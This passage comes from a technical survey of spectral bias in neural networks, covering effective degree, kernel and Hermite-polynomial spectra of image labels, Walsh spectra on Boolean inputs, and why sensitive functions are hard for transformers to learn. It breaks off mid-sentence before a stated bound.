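Between x = −1 and x = 1, T_k swings up and down like a cosine with k half-cycles, squeezed towards the ends. The degree k therefore works much like a frequency. If c_k is the fitted coefficient of T_k, the effective degree of the line is

ED = Σ |c_k| · k,

and a normalised version divides this by Σ |c_k|. Zhang and colleagues average it over many lines. The formula resembles the one for average sensitivity, except that it weights each degree by magnitude and not by energy. They also tried squared coefficients, but absolute values worked better.

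For a class probability that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, the fit is ½ + ½T₁ and the effective degree is 0.5. An abrupt step at the midpoint has coefficients of size 2/(πk) at the odd degrees k. The effective degree multiplies each coefficient's size by k, so every odd degree adds 2/π, or about 0.64. A fit that stops at degree 40, as theirs did, gives about 12.7, and one that stops at 80 would give about twice as much. The measure clearly separates a ramp from a step, but its value for a sharp boundary depends on the cutoff degree.

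In a test on networks that compute exact polynomials, the measure ranked the functions correctly by degree but did not return their actual degrees. For targets of degree 1, 2 and 5, the effective degrees were 0.72, 1.17 and 2.92. Doubling the outputs roughly doubled these values but barely changed the normalised version of the measure.

The main experiment tested whether effective degree predicts how well a network generalises. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of batch size, learning rate and weight penalty, and averaged three runs of each. They fitted polynomials of degree 40 or less to 200 points on each line. Effective degree had a correlation of 0.94 with the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy, and explained 88% of its variance. Sharpness, a common measure of how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly,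 predicted the gap less well. The same held for a small vision transformer, again with 27 combinations.

For ImageNet they used versions of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Other researchers had fine-tuned these versions with many different settings. Networks with a higher effective degree again had larger gaps, both among those trained with Mixup and among those trained without, whereas higher sharpness went with smaller gaps. The reported correlations are somewhat favourable to the measure because the researchers chose the better of the raw and normalised versions for each comparison, and for ImageNet also the best of three ways of compressing the 1,000 outputs. However, they made a similar choice of settings for sharpness.

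The best evidence here that lower degree improves generalisation comes from training runs that added effective degree to the loss as a penalty. A correlation across training settings does not show this. The penalty raised the test accuracy of a small transformer on CIFAR-10 from 87.8% to 90.8%. On ImageNet it raised a larger transformer's accuracy from 71.4% to 72.8% under one training recipe and from 74.4% to 75.0% under another. When the penalty measured degree along lines between pictures of random pixels, the gain on CIFAR-10 vanished, with accuracy at 87.3%. So the gain seems to depend on how the network varies near real pictures rather than on noise.

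The link between lower effective degree and better generalisation seems to conflict with the finding that better classifiers have higher frequencies between classes. Effective degree in CIFAR-10 also mostly describes lines between classes, because nine out of ten random pairs of pictures come from different classes. However, one study compares generalisation gaps and the other compares accuracy, and a network with poor training accuracy can have a small gap and still be inaccurate. The artificial jump created by repeating the line may also contribute. It grows as a network becomes more confident about both end pictures, which can raise the Fourier share even if the output changes no more sharply in between. No experiment has yet applied both measures to the same networks.

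Functions with the same effective degree can also have very different numbers of coefficients. On a single line, one coefficient of ½ at degree 20 gives the same value, 10, as four coefficients of 1 at degrees 1 to 4. Restricting a function of thousands of pixels to a line loses more information. The cube of a single pixel has one term and the sum of all products of three different CIFAR-10 colour values has 4.8 billion, but both are cubics on almost every line. Zhang and colleagues prove that a polynomial almost always keeps its degree on a random line, if pictures fill an open region of pixel space and have a smooth enough distribution there, but they prove nothing similar about the number of terms. The Fourier transform on a line has the same limitation, because waves in many different directions can have the same frequency along it.

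A low effective degree also does not show that a network uses the right features. In another test, each picture combined an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either part was enough to determine the class. Networks trained with and without the penalty both reached over 99.8% accuracy. Randomising the digit reduced both to about 48%, no better than guessing, but randomising the photograph did not lower the accuracy of either.

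### Sensitivity to image frequency

Lines can also separate function frequency from image frequency. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues did this by keeping the function frequency of their label waves at 0.038 and varying the wave along one pattern of brightness at a time, from broad gradients to fine textures. All six CIFAR-10 networks learned the wave more readily along patterns of low but nonzero image frequency.

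Natural pictures contain mostly such patterns, so a wave along them has more varied training examples. But the design of convolutional networks might also produce the preference. Lin, Gao and Sang (2022), in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, link it to the data. They report that the amount of each image frequency in a dataset mainly affects which frequencies a network learns first, and that consistency within classes mainly affects how well the network uses those frequencies to tell classes apart.

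Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, measured this kind of sensitivity in CLIP. They split each picture into low, middle and high bands of image frequencies, with boundaries at 25% and 80% of the maximum. They moved one band of a picture towards the same band of another picture and left the other bands unchanged. The sensitivity to a band is the total movement of the network's score along this path, divided by the distance between the two pictures in that band. Their measure of simplicity is the ratio of low-band to high-band sensitivity.

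To change this ratio, they replaced the ReLU units of two ResNets with smoother ones. In a vision transformer, they rescaled the normalisation layers, where a smaller scale should give a simpler function. They then fine-tuned the networks on CIFAR-10 and compared the result with total variation, which is how much the score moves along straight lines between pictures.

| Network and setting | Total-variation measure | Low-band sensitivity | High-band sensitivity | Ratio |
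|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard ReLU | 0.31 | 3.28 | 2.06 | 1.59 |
| ResNet-50, smoothest units | 0.31 | 3.22 | 1.33 | 2.42 |
| ResNet-101, standard ReLU | 0.23 | 4.24 | 7.45 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-101, smoothest units | 0.24 | 4.03 | 3.00 | 1.34 |
| Transformer, largest scale | 0.28 | 3.11 | 1.18 | 2.64 |
| Transformer, smallest scale | 0.32 | 2.55 | 0.77 | 3.31 |

Smoother units reduced the high-band sensitivity of ResNet-50 by a third but left the total-variation measure unchanged. This difference is plausible because two photographs differ mostly in their low image frequencies, so a line between them barely tests how a network responds to fine texture. Chang and colleagues conclude that their ratio is the better measure of simplicity.

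But the ratio doesn't measure function frequency. The linear checkerboard detector described earlier would have a ratio of zero, the most complex score possible, even though its normalised effective degree would be at most one. The band sensitivities measure how far the output moves, so they don't distinguish a steady rise from repeated swings up and down. Total variation in this form has a similar weakness, because a steep straight slope also increases it.

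The two kinds of frequency may still be related in trained networks. Mehrpanah and colleagues studied the gradient of a network's output with respect to each pixel, which can be viewed as an image. They argue that when neighbouring pixels have similar values, a heavier high-frequency tail in the network's function produces a heavier high-frequency tail in this gradient image. To test this, they trained networks that differed only in the smoothness of their ReLU units on CIFAR-10, pictures of clothing and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Networks with sharper units had gradient images with more fine detail on average. The experiment measured only the gradient images, because the spectrum of the function itself can't be measured, so the link between that spectrum and the images depends on their theory.

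The finding matters for gradient pictures used to explain a network's predictions, which people often smooth to make them readable, for example by averaging over noisy copies of the input. According to Mehrpanah and colleagues, the smoothed picture explains a smoother substitute for the network that lacks some of its high-frequency content. The picture looks clearer because it omits some of what the network does.

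### Tasks that need a more complex function

How strongly a network should prefer low frequencies depends on the task. The best setting for Chang and colleagues' ResNets was smoother on CIFAR-10 and related test sets than on iWildCam, a set of detailed wildlife photographs. One of the smoother settings raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures from 96.0% to 96.7%, but lowered its accuracy from 41% to 27% on pictures altered by a standard attack to fool it.

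Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched more widely, using an algorithm to design the activation function (the function each unit applies to its input) that gave the best results on held-out data for each dataset. They measured complexity by total variation along lines between training examples with different labels. They first subtracted the straight line joining the outputs at the two ends, so that a steady slope would not count as complexity. On the dataset where they report a comparison, this measure agreed closely with one based on Fourier coefficients.

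On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two similar image datasets, the search for better activation functions improved little on ReLU. Starting from ReLU, the search arrived at a smooth variant already in common use. A bias toward simple functions therefore suits these tasks.

The result changed when the network had to predict the class number as a single value, as in the first frequency-principle experiments. With four hidden layers, accuracy rose from 43% to 54% on photographs of house numbers and from 16% to 23% on CIFAR-10. The more accurate networks computed more complex functions, which was not true in ordinary classification. A single output that goes from class 2 to class 7 has to pass quickly through the values for 3, 4, 5 and 6, or it will predict those classes on the way. Both tasks use the same pictures, so the complexity a network needs also depends on how the labels are encoded.

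Tabular data often needs complex functions too, because a small change in one entry, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which divide the data at sharp thresholds. Networks with the learned activation functions did about as well as the trees, and had sharper transitions than the ReLU networks. But the level of complexity that gave the best accuracy differed between datasets, and ReLU networks did well on some. On modular addition, in which sums start again from zero after a fixed number, a network with a learned wave-like activation function generalised about ten times sooner than one with ReLU.

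A new activation function changes more than the frequencies a network is biased toward, so complexity may not explain every gain in accuracy. Teney and colleagues found that on the house-number photographs, networks with learned activation functions and networks with ReLU could be equally complex and still differ in accuracy.

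## Polynomial and kernel spectra under the real distribution of images

Measurements along straight lines do not show how many coefficients a network's function needs. Counting them requires a basis that is orthonormal under the real distribution of images, which the standard Fourier and Walsh bases are not. Kernels, which researchers mostly use to predict how much data a learning task needs, provide such a basis.

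### A basis made from the pictures

A kernel K(x, x′) scores how similar two pictures are. The Gaussian kernel e^(−‖x−x′‖²/2σ²), for example, equals 1 for identical pictures and falls towards 0 as their distance grows beyond the width σ. The neural tangent kernel from the theory of wide networks is another example. An eigenfunction φ of the kernel, with eigenvalue λ, satisfies

average over x′ of K(x, x′) · φ(x′) = λ · φ(x),

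where x′ runs over pictures as often as they occur in the data. If φ changes slowly between similar pictures, this averaging barely shrinks it and λ is large. If φ changes quickly, its positive and negative values cancel and λ is small. The average product of two eigenfunctions with different eigenvalues is always zero, so scaling each eigenfunction to a mean square of 1 gives an orthonormal basis on the real pictures.

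In practice, researchers take n pictures, compute the kernel for every pair and find the eigenvectors of the resulting n × n table. Each eigenvector lists the approximate values of one eigenfunction on the n pictures. The coefficient of the labels on eigenfunction φᵢ is

vᵢ = average of label · φᵢ(x),

and Parseval's identity holds as before. Putting a trained network's output in place of the label gives the network's own spectrum. As with Fourier coefficients, this requires pictures that the network has not trained on.

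Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, summarise such a spectrum with a cumulative energy curve,

C(k) = (v₁² + … + v_k²) / (v₁² + v₂² + …),

the share of the energy on the k eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues. If two classes are equally common and have the labels +1 and −1, C(k) is also the R² of a surrogate that keeps those k terms. The curve takes the terms in order of eigenvalue. A surrogate that picked the largest coefficients instead might reach the same R² with fewer terms.

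### How well a kernel matches a task

Kernel regression predicts a new picture's label from a weighted sum of the kernel values between that picture and the training pictures. An infinitely wide network trained to zero squared error computes the same function as kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel, so results about one apply to the other.

Canatar and colleagues worked out what kernel regression learns from P training pictures. Averaged over possible training sets, the learned function's coefficient on φᵢ is

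vᵢ · Pλᵢ / (Pλᵢ + κ),

where κ is the same for every term. Terms with Pλᵢ far above κ come out nearly right, and terms far below it nearly vanish. The learned function therefore has a more concentrated spectrum than the labels, and it gains terms with smaller eigenvalues as the training set grows.

One test of the theory used the kernel of a two-layer network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and 8s from 9s. The kernel had very similar eigenvalues on both pairs of digits, but the cumulative curve rose faster for 0s and 1s, and the test error also fell faster. With a Gaussian kernel, MNIST and CIFAR-10 also had similar eigenvalues but very different cumulative curves. How concentrated the spectrum is thus depends heavily on the labels, and two tasks with similar eigenvalues can need very different numbers of terms.

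### Power-law tails

Canatar and colleagues plot their curves, while Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, fitted power laws to the energy beyond the first k eigenfunctions. They labelled MNIST digits as odd or even and divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. The remaining energy fell roughly as k^−0.36 on MNIST and k^−0.07 on CIFAR-10.

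The test errors support these fits. With n training images, kernel regression learns roughly the first n coefficients, so its squared error should roughly equal the energy in the remaining coefficients. Spigler and colleagues measured errors that fell as n^−0.4 on MNIST and n^−0.1 on CIFAR-10, with little difference between a Gaussian kernel and a more sharply peaked one.

The exponent has a large effect on the number of terms. If the share of energy beyond the first k terms is k^−a, the first k terms hold 90% when k^−a = 0.1, which gives

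k = 10^(1/a).

This is 10 terms for a = 1, about 2,150 for a = 0.3, and ten billion for a = 0.1. Halving the remaining energy multiplies the number of terms by 2^(1/a) from any starting point on the curve.

Other measurements report the exponent a through two numbers, α and r. *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* (Cui, Loureiro and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the kernel's eigenvalues fall as k^−α and defines r so that the energy of the labels' k-th term falls as k^−(1+2αr). The total energy beyond the k-th term then falls as k^−2αr, so a = 2αr. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) uses the same form for MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Error Scaling Laws for Kernel Classification under Source and Capacity Conditions* (2022) gives values of α and r for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with two kernels.

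The table converts these results to a common form. The third column assumes that the power law holds from the first term.

| Labels and source | Tail exponent a | Terms for 90% | Factor that halves the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even (Spigler and colleagues) | 0.36 | 600 | 7 |
| MNIST, odd or even, Gaussian kernel (Cui and colleagues) | 0.32 | 1,300 | 9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts or coats (Cui and colleagues) | 0.34 | 900 | 8 |
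| Critical temperature of superconductors, from 81 attributes (Cui and colleagues) | 0.25 | 10,000 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian kernel (*Error Scaling Laws*) | 0.23 | 22,000 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, polynomial kernel (*Error Scaling Laws*) | 0.21 | 58,000 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10, two groups of classes (Spigler and colleagues) | 0.07 | 2 × 10^14 | 20,000 |

The counts for 90% are rough. If the true tail were half as high at every k, the first count would drop from 600 to about 90 and the last from 2 × 10^14 to 10^10. The factors in the last column would stay the same. The largest counts are also extrapolations far beyond the data, because a sample of 10,000 pictures has only 10,000 eigenvectors. Cui and colleagues note that there is no firm reason to expect a power law on real data, and that their exponents vary slightly with how they are fitted.

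Within the measured range and under the same assumption, the MNIST exponent of 0.36 puts 56% of the energy in the first ten terms, 81% in the first hundred and 96% in the first 10,000. The MNIST labels therefore have a few strong terms and a moderate tail. For the CIFAR-10 labels, with an exponent of 0.07, the shares are 15%, 28% and 48%, so more than half of the energy lies beyond the first 10,000 terms.

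The exponents for CIFAR-10 differ by a factor of three, perhaps because the studies used different kernels and fitted different parts of the curve. Even the most favourable exponent, 0.23, implies that reaching 90% takes more terms than could be obtained from the 10,000 images used to estimate it.

A slow tail can come from wrong labels or from correct labels that pixel similarity can't predict. Random labels would spread their energy evenly over all the eigenvectors, and any unpredictable part of the correct labels looks much the same. *More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) proves that, in high dimensions, regression with noisy labels is indistinguishable from regression with exact labels and a complicated target. CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels, so most of its tail probably comes from the mismatch between the kernel's measure of similarity and the image classes.

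The function that kernel regression learns is concentrated on fewer terms than the labels are. Suppose the regression trains on 50,000 images, learns the first 50,000 coefficients exactly and learns none of the others. Then about 380 terms hold 90% of the learned function's energy if a = 0.36, and about 11,000 do if a = 0.07.

### Hermite polynomials on photographs

The eigenfunctions discussed so far were computed numerically. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull et al., 2025) gives a formula for them that works well on several image datasets. It applies to kernels that depend only on the lengths of the two image vectors and the angle between them, including the Gaussian kernel and the neural tangent kernels of dense networks.

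The formula starts from the principal components, the directions along which the pictures vary most. Let γᵢ be the variance of the pictures along component i, and let zᵢ be a picture's position along it, rescaled to have variance 1. The building blocks are the Hermite polynomials,

h₀(z) = 1, h₁(z) = z, h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6,

and so on. They are orthonormal when z has a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. Each proposed eigenfunction is a product of such polynomials in different components, such as h₂(z₁) · h₁(z₄), and its degree is the sum of their degrees, here 3. Its eigenvalue is

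λ = c(degree) · product of the variances γᵢ, one factor for each time component i appears,

so the example has eigenvalue c(3) · γ₁² · γ₄. The kernel enters only through the numbers c.

The derivation is simplest with one input x and a wide Gaussian kernel. Such a kernel is nearly a sum of terms in 1, x, x², and so on, each much smaller than the one before. The constant dominates and becomes the top eigenfunction, and x becomes the second. The third must come from x², but x² has a nonzero average and so overlaps with the constant. When x has variance 1, subtracting that overlap leaves x² − 1, which is h₂ up to scale. Repeating the step produces the other Hermite polynomials. If x were spread uniformly over an interval, the same steps would give the Legendre polynomials instead.

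The eigenvalues rank polynomials by the variance of their components as well as by degree. For a Gaussian kernel, each factor of component i multiplies the eigenvalue by γᵢ/σ². If this ratio is 0.1 for the first component, the quadratic h₂(z₁) has eigenvalue 0.01 relative to the constant. The linear term of a component with a twentieth of the first one's variance has eigenvalue 0.005. The kernel therefore ranks a quadratic function of broad variation above a linear function of fine variation.

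Karkada and colleagues proved the formula for Gaussian data in limiting cases, such as a very wide Gaussian kernel. They then compared it with numerically computed eigenfunctions on CIFAR-5m (over five million artificial images resembling CIFAR-10), photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. The formula matched well on all three, though for the last two they first evened out the variances somewhat and scaled every image to the same length. It failed for narrow kernels and, for some kernels, when a few components held most of the variance.

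The leading principal components of photographs are fairly close to Gaussian, though the photographs themselves are not. MNIST is further from Gaussian, and a table of mushroom attributes is not Gaussian at all. The formula became less accurate in the same order, so polynomials describe the kernel basis better for more complex images.

Karkada and colleagues expanded labels in this basis by evaluating up to 30,000 polynomials on 80,000 images. Averaging the product of the labels and each polynomial overestimated the energy, because the data is slightly non-Gaussian, which makes the polynomials overlap. They therefore subtracted the overlaps in order of increasing degree, as one does for dependent bits. They used the resulting coefficients to accurately predict test errors for tasks such as separating vehicles from animals. They report that real labels "often contain much power in a few early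 modes". This is compatible with a slow tail, because the first terms of a power law are the largest even if they hold a small part of the total.

The match between polynomials and eigenfunctions does not guarantee that a function has a similar number of large coefficients in both bases. Karkada and colleagues compared groups of eigenfunctions with similar eigenvalues, because functions within a group can mix freely. One large coefficient on a polynomial could therefore become many small ones on the kernel's eigenfunctions, or the reverse, without moving energy to a different range of eigenvalues. *Learning between the peaks* (2026) needs a stronger statement for its theory of kernel regression, and conjectures that the squared coefficients have asymptotically the same distribution in both bases.

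How far the formula extends beyond images depends on the data. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) uses it for models that infer a task from examples in their input. With a single task, the data are exactly Gaussian and the Hermite polynomials apply. Mixing several tasks makes the context non-Gaussian, and the eigenfunctions deviate from these polynomials.

### The order in which networks learn the polynomials

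Kernel regression needs fewer images to learn polynomials with larger eigenvalues. Karkada and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks also need fewer training steps to learn these polynomials. They trained dense ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 8,192 units, each on a single Hermite polynomial of either Gaussian data or CIFAR-5m images, and counted the steps until the squared error fell to 0.1.

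The training time needed to learn a polynomial was proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is its eigenvalue from the formula. A polynomial with a hundredth of the eigenvalue took ten times as long to learn. This refines the rule that networks learn low frequencies first, because λ also depends on how much the images vary along each component.

These networks learned features, in that their first layers came to put more weight on the input directions that the target depended on. When the researchers rescaled the outputs so that the tangent kernel stayed nearly fixed, the time became proportional to 1/λ, as kernel theory predicts, and the same polynomial took a hundred times as long. Strengthening feature learning beyond the usual level reduced the factor to about six. Feature learning therefore preserved the order in which the polynomials were learned but reduced the relative time needed for the difficult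 ones. On synthetic Gaussian data, the square-root relation held when the depth, width, learning rate or batch size changed.

Each network had only one polynomial to learn, so the experiment doesn't show which polynomials a classifier learns first from real labels. A network might learn several related polynomials together if they share a useful feature. The experiment also measured the time to reach a fixed error, so it doesn't give energy shares for a trained classifier.

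### What carries over to networks that learn features

The spectrum of the labels constrains the spectrum of any accurate network, however it learned. If a classifier outputs +1 or −1 and is wrong on 1% of pictures, it differs from the labels by 2 on those pictures, so the mean squared difference is 0.04. The squared differences between the classifier's coefficients and the labels' therefore add up to at most 0.04 over any set of eigenfunctions. If 52% of the label energy lies beyond the first 10,000 eigenfunctions, as an exponent of 0.07 implies, then at least (√0.52 − √0.04)², or 27%, of the classifier's energy must lie there too. With an exponent of 0.22, near the higher estimates for CIFAR-10, the guaranteed share is only about 3%.

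In a fixed basis, then, feature learning cannot make an accurate network's spectrum much more concentrated than that of the labels, but it can produce a basis in which the spectrum is more concentrated. For example, let z₁ to z₁₀₀ be independent standard Gaussian components, and let u be their sum divided by 10. The function h₂(u) is a single term in a basis that has u as a coordinate, but it has 5,050 terms in the original components. Of these, 4,950, one for each pair of components, hold 99% of the energy in equal parts, so reaching 90% takes 4,500 terms. The function has degree 2 in both bases.

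*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) analyses a model of this kind with Gaussian inputs. With d inputs, there are (d+k−1)!/(k!(d−1)!) Hermite polynomials of degree exactly k. For the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, there are 4.7 million of degree 2. The features that matter occupy a much smaller subspace of these polynomials, and a network that finds it needs far fewer terms.

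Wei and colleagues computed tangent kernels from ResNets before and after training on ImageNet, then expanded the labels of other datasets in each kernel's eigenfunctions. Eigenvalues from a finite sample converge slowly to their true values, so the researchers estimated the exponents from how other quantities, such as the fit to the labels, changed with the number of images and the strength of the penalty on large weights.

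| Labels and network | Exponent a, random weights | Exponent a, after ImageNet | Halving factor, random weights | Halving factor, after ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.066 | 0.181 | 36,000 | 46 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 0.016 | 0.128 | over 10^18 | 225 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.195 | 0.204 | 35 | 30 |

The estimates predicted how fast the error of kernel regression falls with more data. For CIFAR-10, the error exponents were 0.059 before training and 0.162 after, close to the values in the table. Training on ImageNet made the label tail fall much faster for the two sets of photographs, but hardly changed it for the small grey pictures of clothing. Even after training, the tails remained long, with an exponent of only 0.087 on Food-101, a collection of photographs of dishes.

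Wei and colleagues found that the kernel's eigenvalues fell more slowly after training on ImageNet than before. The label tail improved because the leading eigenfunctions matched the classes better, not because the kernel became simpler. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020) reports a faster fall on a toy task, in which a dense network learns whether a point in a square lies inside a disc. During training, the twentieth eigenvalue dropped from 1.5% to 0.2% of the first, and the disc's boundary appeared in the top eigenfunctions. One likely reason for the difference is that the toy task has two classes, whereas ImageNet requires features for a thousand.

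Concentration also depends on how strongly a network learns features, which varies with its design and training. In *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (2021), a single number, the feature learning rate, controls both how much training speeds up and how well the final kernel matches the task. The theory covers deep linear networks and, approximately, two-layer ReLU networks. However, *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) argues that a better match need not explain why a network generalises, because the match and generalisation do not always improve together. The paper also plots cumulative curves for dense and convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10.

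Regression with a trained network's kernel only approximates what further training can do. On CIFAR-10, regression with the kernel of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 had a test error of 6.7%, compared with 4.3% when Wei and colleagues trained the whole network further. A short expansion in the kernel's eigenfunctions also doesn't give a short formula in the pixels, because each eigenfunction depends on all the network's weights and can be as hard to interpret as the network's output. Each Hermite polynomial, by contrast, has an explicit formula in a few principal components.

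## Low-degree bias on Boolean inputs and in text classification

When a dense network's inputs are two-valued and all input settings are equally likely, the parities are eigenfunctions of its kernels. Each parity is a product of inputs, so this basis is explicit as well as natural for the network. Much of the research on Walsh spectra therefore uses random bits.

The usual summary of this research, that networks are biased toward low-degree functions, merges findings about untrained networks, networks trained on artificial functions, and real data. For example, *Can Transformers Really Do It All? (2026)* groups work on low sensitivity, shortcuts in pretrained models, and short programs under simplicity bias.

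### Networks before training

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) gave networks random weights and rounded their outputs to two values, so that each network computed a Boolean function. There are about 3 × 10^38 Boolean functions of seven bits, but a few simple ones appeared repeatedly. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 ReLU networks, each with two hidden layers of 40 units. A single function made up more than 10% of the sample. When they replaced ReLU with erf, a smooth S-shaped function, and drew the weights from wider distributions, functions repeated less often. At the widest setting, no function appeared twice.

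Yang and Salman explain the difference with the conjugate kernel, which gives the average product of a random network's outputs on two inputs. They prove that every parity is an eigenfunction of this kernel, and that its eigenvalue μ depends only on its degree. In a very wide random network, each Walsh coefficient of degree k is an independent Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance μ_k. With n inputs there are C(n,k) parities of degree k, so the expected share of energy at that degree is

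C(n,k) · μ_k / Σ_j C(n,j) · μ_j.

For the ReLU networks, the constant term holds more than 80% of this total. A typical network is therefore almost constant, which is why the same function appears repeatedly. For erf networks without biases, most of the energy is at degree one. With 32 layers and large weights, the eigenvalues are equal at all odd degrees and zero at all even ones, so these networks are not biased toward the lower odd degrees. For dense networks in general, Yang and Salman prove only that the eigenvalues never increase from one even degree to the next, or from one odd degree to the next. *Neural Redshift* (2024) likewise finds that random networks are biased toward a level of complexity that depends on their design and need not be low, though ReLU makes it low.

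The formula also implies that all parities of the same degree have the same expected energy in a wide random network, so its spectrum is not sparse within a degree. With 128 inputs, capturing 90% of the energy at degree two takes about 3,600 of the 8,128 parities of that degree.

Network depth changes the bias toward low degrees. Yang and Salman computed the eigenvalues of the conjugate kernel and the neural tangent kernel for 128 inputs and up to 128 layers. The depth that gives degree k its largest share of the energy increases with k, and adding layers beyond that depth lowers the share. When they trained ReLU networks on polynomials of different degrees, the best depth also increased with the degree, although the networks did badly at every depth on the higher degrees. The tangent kernel usually gives high degrees a larger share than the conjugate kernel does, and training all layers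 worked better on complex targets than training only the last.

### Learning artificial functions

Many functions usually fit the same training data, and a network's bias helps determine which one it learns. Abbe and co-authors (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, proposed that networks learn the function with the lowest degree profile. A degree profile lists a function's energy at each degree, and minimizing it means reducing energy at the highest degrees first.

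A bias toward low degree can make the learned function less sparse. Suppose the target is the parity of ten bits, and every training input has at most one bit equal to −1. The parity is then 1 if all the bits are +1, and −1 otherwise. The function x₁ + … + x₁₀ − 9 has the same values on these inputs but only degree one. A network with this bias would learn this function instead of the parity, and it has eleven nonzero Walsh coefficients where the parity has one.

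Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, note that Abbe and co-authors proved the low-degree bias only for two simplified kinds of model, and that their evidence for transformers came from three example functions.

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compares transformers, the networks behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one element at a time. With random weights, transformers had lower average sensitivity than LSTMs. Transformers also learned functions of a few input bits even when some training labels were wrong. Their sensitivity rose during training, including on text labelled by sentiment.

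"Sparse" in that title means a function depends on few inputs. A function of k inputs has at most 2^k nonzero Walsh coefficients and none above degree k, so success on such functions doesn't show whether a network is biased toward low degree or toward few coefficients.

LSTMs are also biased towards low sensitivity. In *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021) trained them on random functions of 7, 10 or 15 bits, each with its energy confined to two or three neighbouring degrees. The LSTMs fitted the low-sensitivity functions perfectly, but did little better than chance on the high-sensitivity ones after 100,000 steps, even though the training examples came from all possible inputs. Degree alone does not determine how hard a function is to learn, however, because Hahn and Rofin report that recurrent networks, which include LSTMs,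 easily learn the parity of all the bits. A network that reads the bits in order can compute this parity by storing one value and changing its sign at every −1.

The clearest test of degree against sparsity comes from Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2023), in *A Scalable Walsh-Hadamard Regularizer to Overcome the Low-degree Spectral Bias*. Their targets had ten input bits and five equal Walsh coefficients, one at each degree from one to five. They trained dense networks on 200 of the 1,024 possible inputs and averaged the results over 125 runs. The input space was small enough that they could compute all 1,024 coefficients of a network after every epoch.

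The networks learned the low-degree coefficients first and never properly learned the high-degree ones. They also acquired many low-degree coefficients that the target did not have. At degrees two and three, the error fell at first and then rose, while the energy kept growing. The networks' spectra were thus lower-degree than the target's but less sparse. One likely reason is that the 386 parities of degree four or less are more than enough to fit 200 examples, so a network can match the training labels with a mixture of low-degree terms that is wrong on other inputs.

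*Spectral Regularization Allows Data-frugal Learning over Combinatorial Spaces* (2022) similarly describes the bias of networks as one towards "dense and low-frequency" spectra.

Gorji and colleagues countered the bias by penalising the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which pushes small coefficients to zero. Computing this sum exactly would require running the network on all 2^n inputs. Instead, they ran it on 2^b inputs chosen so that a short Walsh transform gives the sums of 2^b groups of coefficients. They penalised the absolute values of these sums and formed new groups at every training step, so that two large coefficients would rarely keep cancelling each other. With b = 8, the networks recovered more of the high-degree terms and learned fewer false low-degree ones. The method also improved predictions for targets with 25 coefficients and up to 100 inputs.

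The bias also makes transformers worse at learning Boolean functions when the input bits are noisy, according to *Trapped by simplicity* (2026). This may be because noise shrinks high-degree coefficients the most. If noise flips each bit with probability 0.1, the average label for a given noisy input is a function whose degree-k coefficients are 0.8^k times the original ones. Degree-five coefficients shrink to about a third of their original size, so the best fit to the noisy data already has lower degree than the target.

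Kumar, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable phases of matter*, found a similar failure in networks that learn to generate bit patterns. The patterns came from a simulated quantum error-correcting code on a 7 × 7 grid and always had the same overall parity. When the code's error rate exceeded about 11%, a convolutional network failed to learn this parity.

### Why sensitive functions are hard for transformers

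Earlier theory could not explain which functions are hard for transformers to learn. Some results showed that transformers can represent the parity of all the bits, but not why they rarely learn it in training. Other results bounded how much one bit could affect the output, and wrongly implied that even copying the first bit should be hard. Hahn and Rofin instead studied how a transformer's function changes when its weights change slightly.

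Attention averages over all n positions, so flipping one bit usually changes the result by only about 1/n. To respond strongly to every bit, a transformer must amplify these small changes. It can do so through its layer normalisation, which divides a set of values by their standard deviation. If the values are almost equal, their standard deviation is small, so dividing by it magnifies their differences.

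Hahn and Rofin prove that, for an average sensitivity s,

C · average of (amplification)² ≥ s / √(n log n) − H/n.

Here H is the number of attention heads (parallel averaging units) in each layer, and C grows with the size of the weights. The parity of all n bits has s = n, so the left-hand side must grow almost as fast as √n. A transformer can achieve this with larger weights or more amplification. The majority function has a sensitivity of about √n, so the inequality does not require the left-hand side to grow.

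They then prove that strong amplification is fragile. Small random changes to the weights usually destroy it, and the function loses much of its sensitivity. For a transformer with outputs +1 and −1 whose layers are wide relative to their number, the expected squared change in the output is at least

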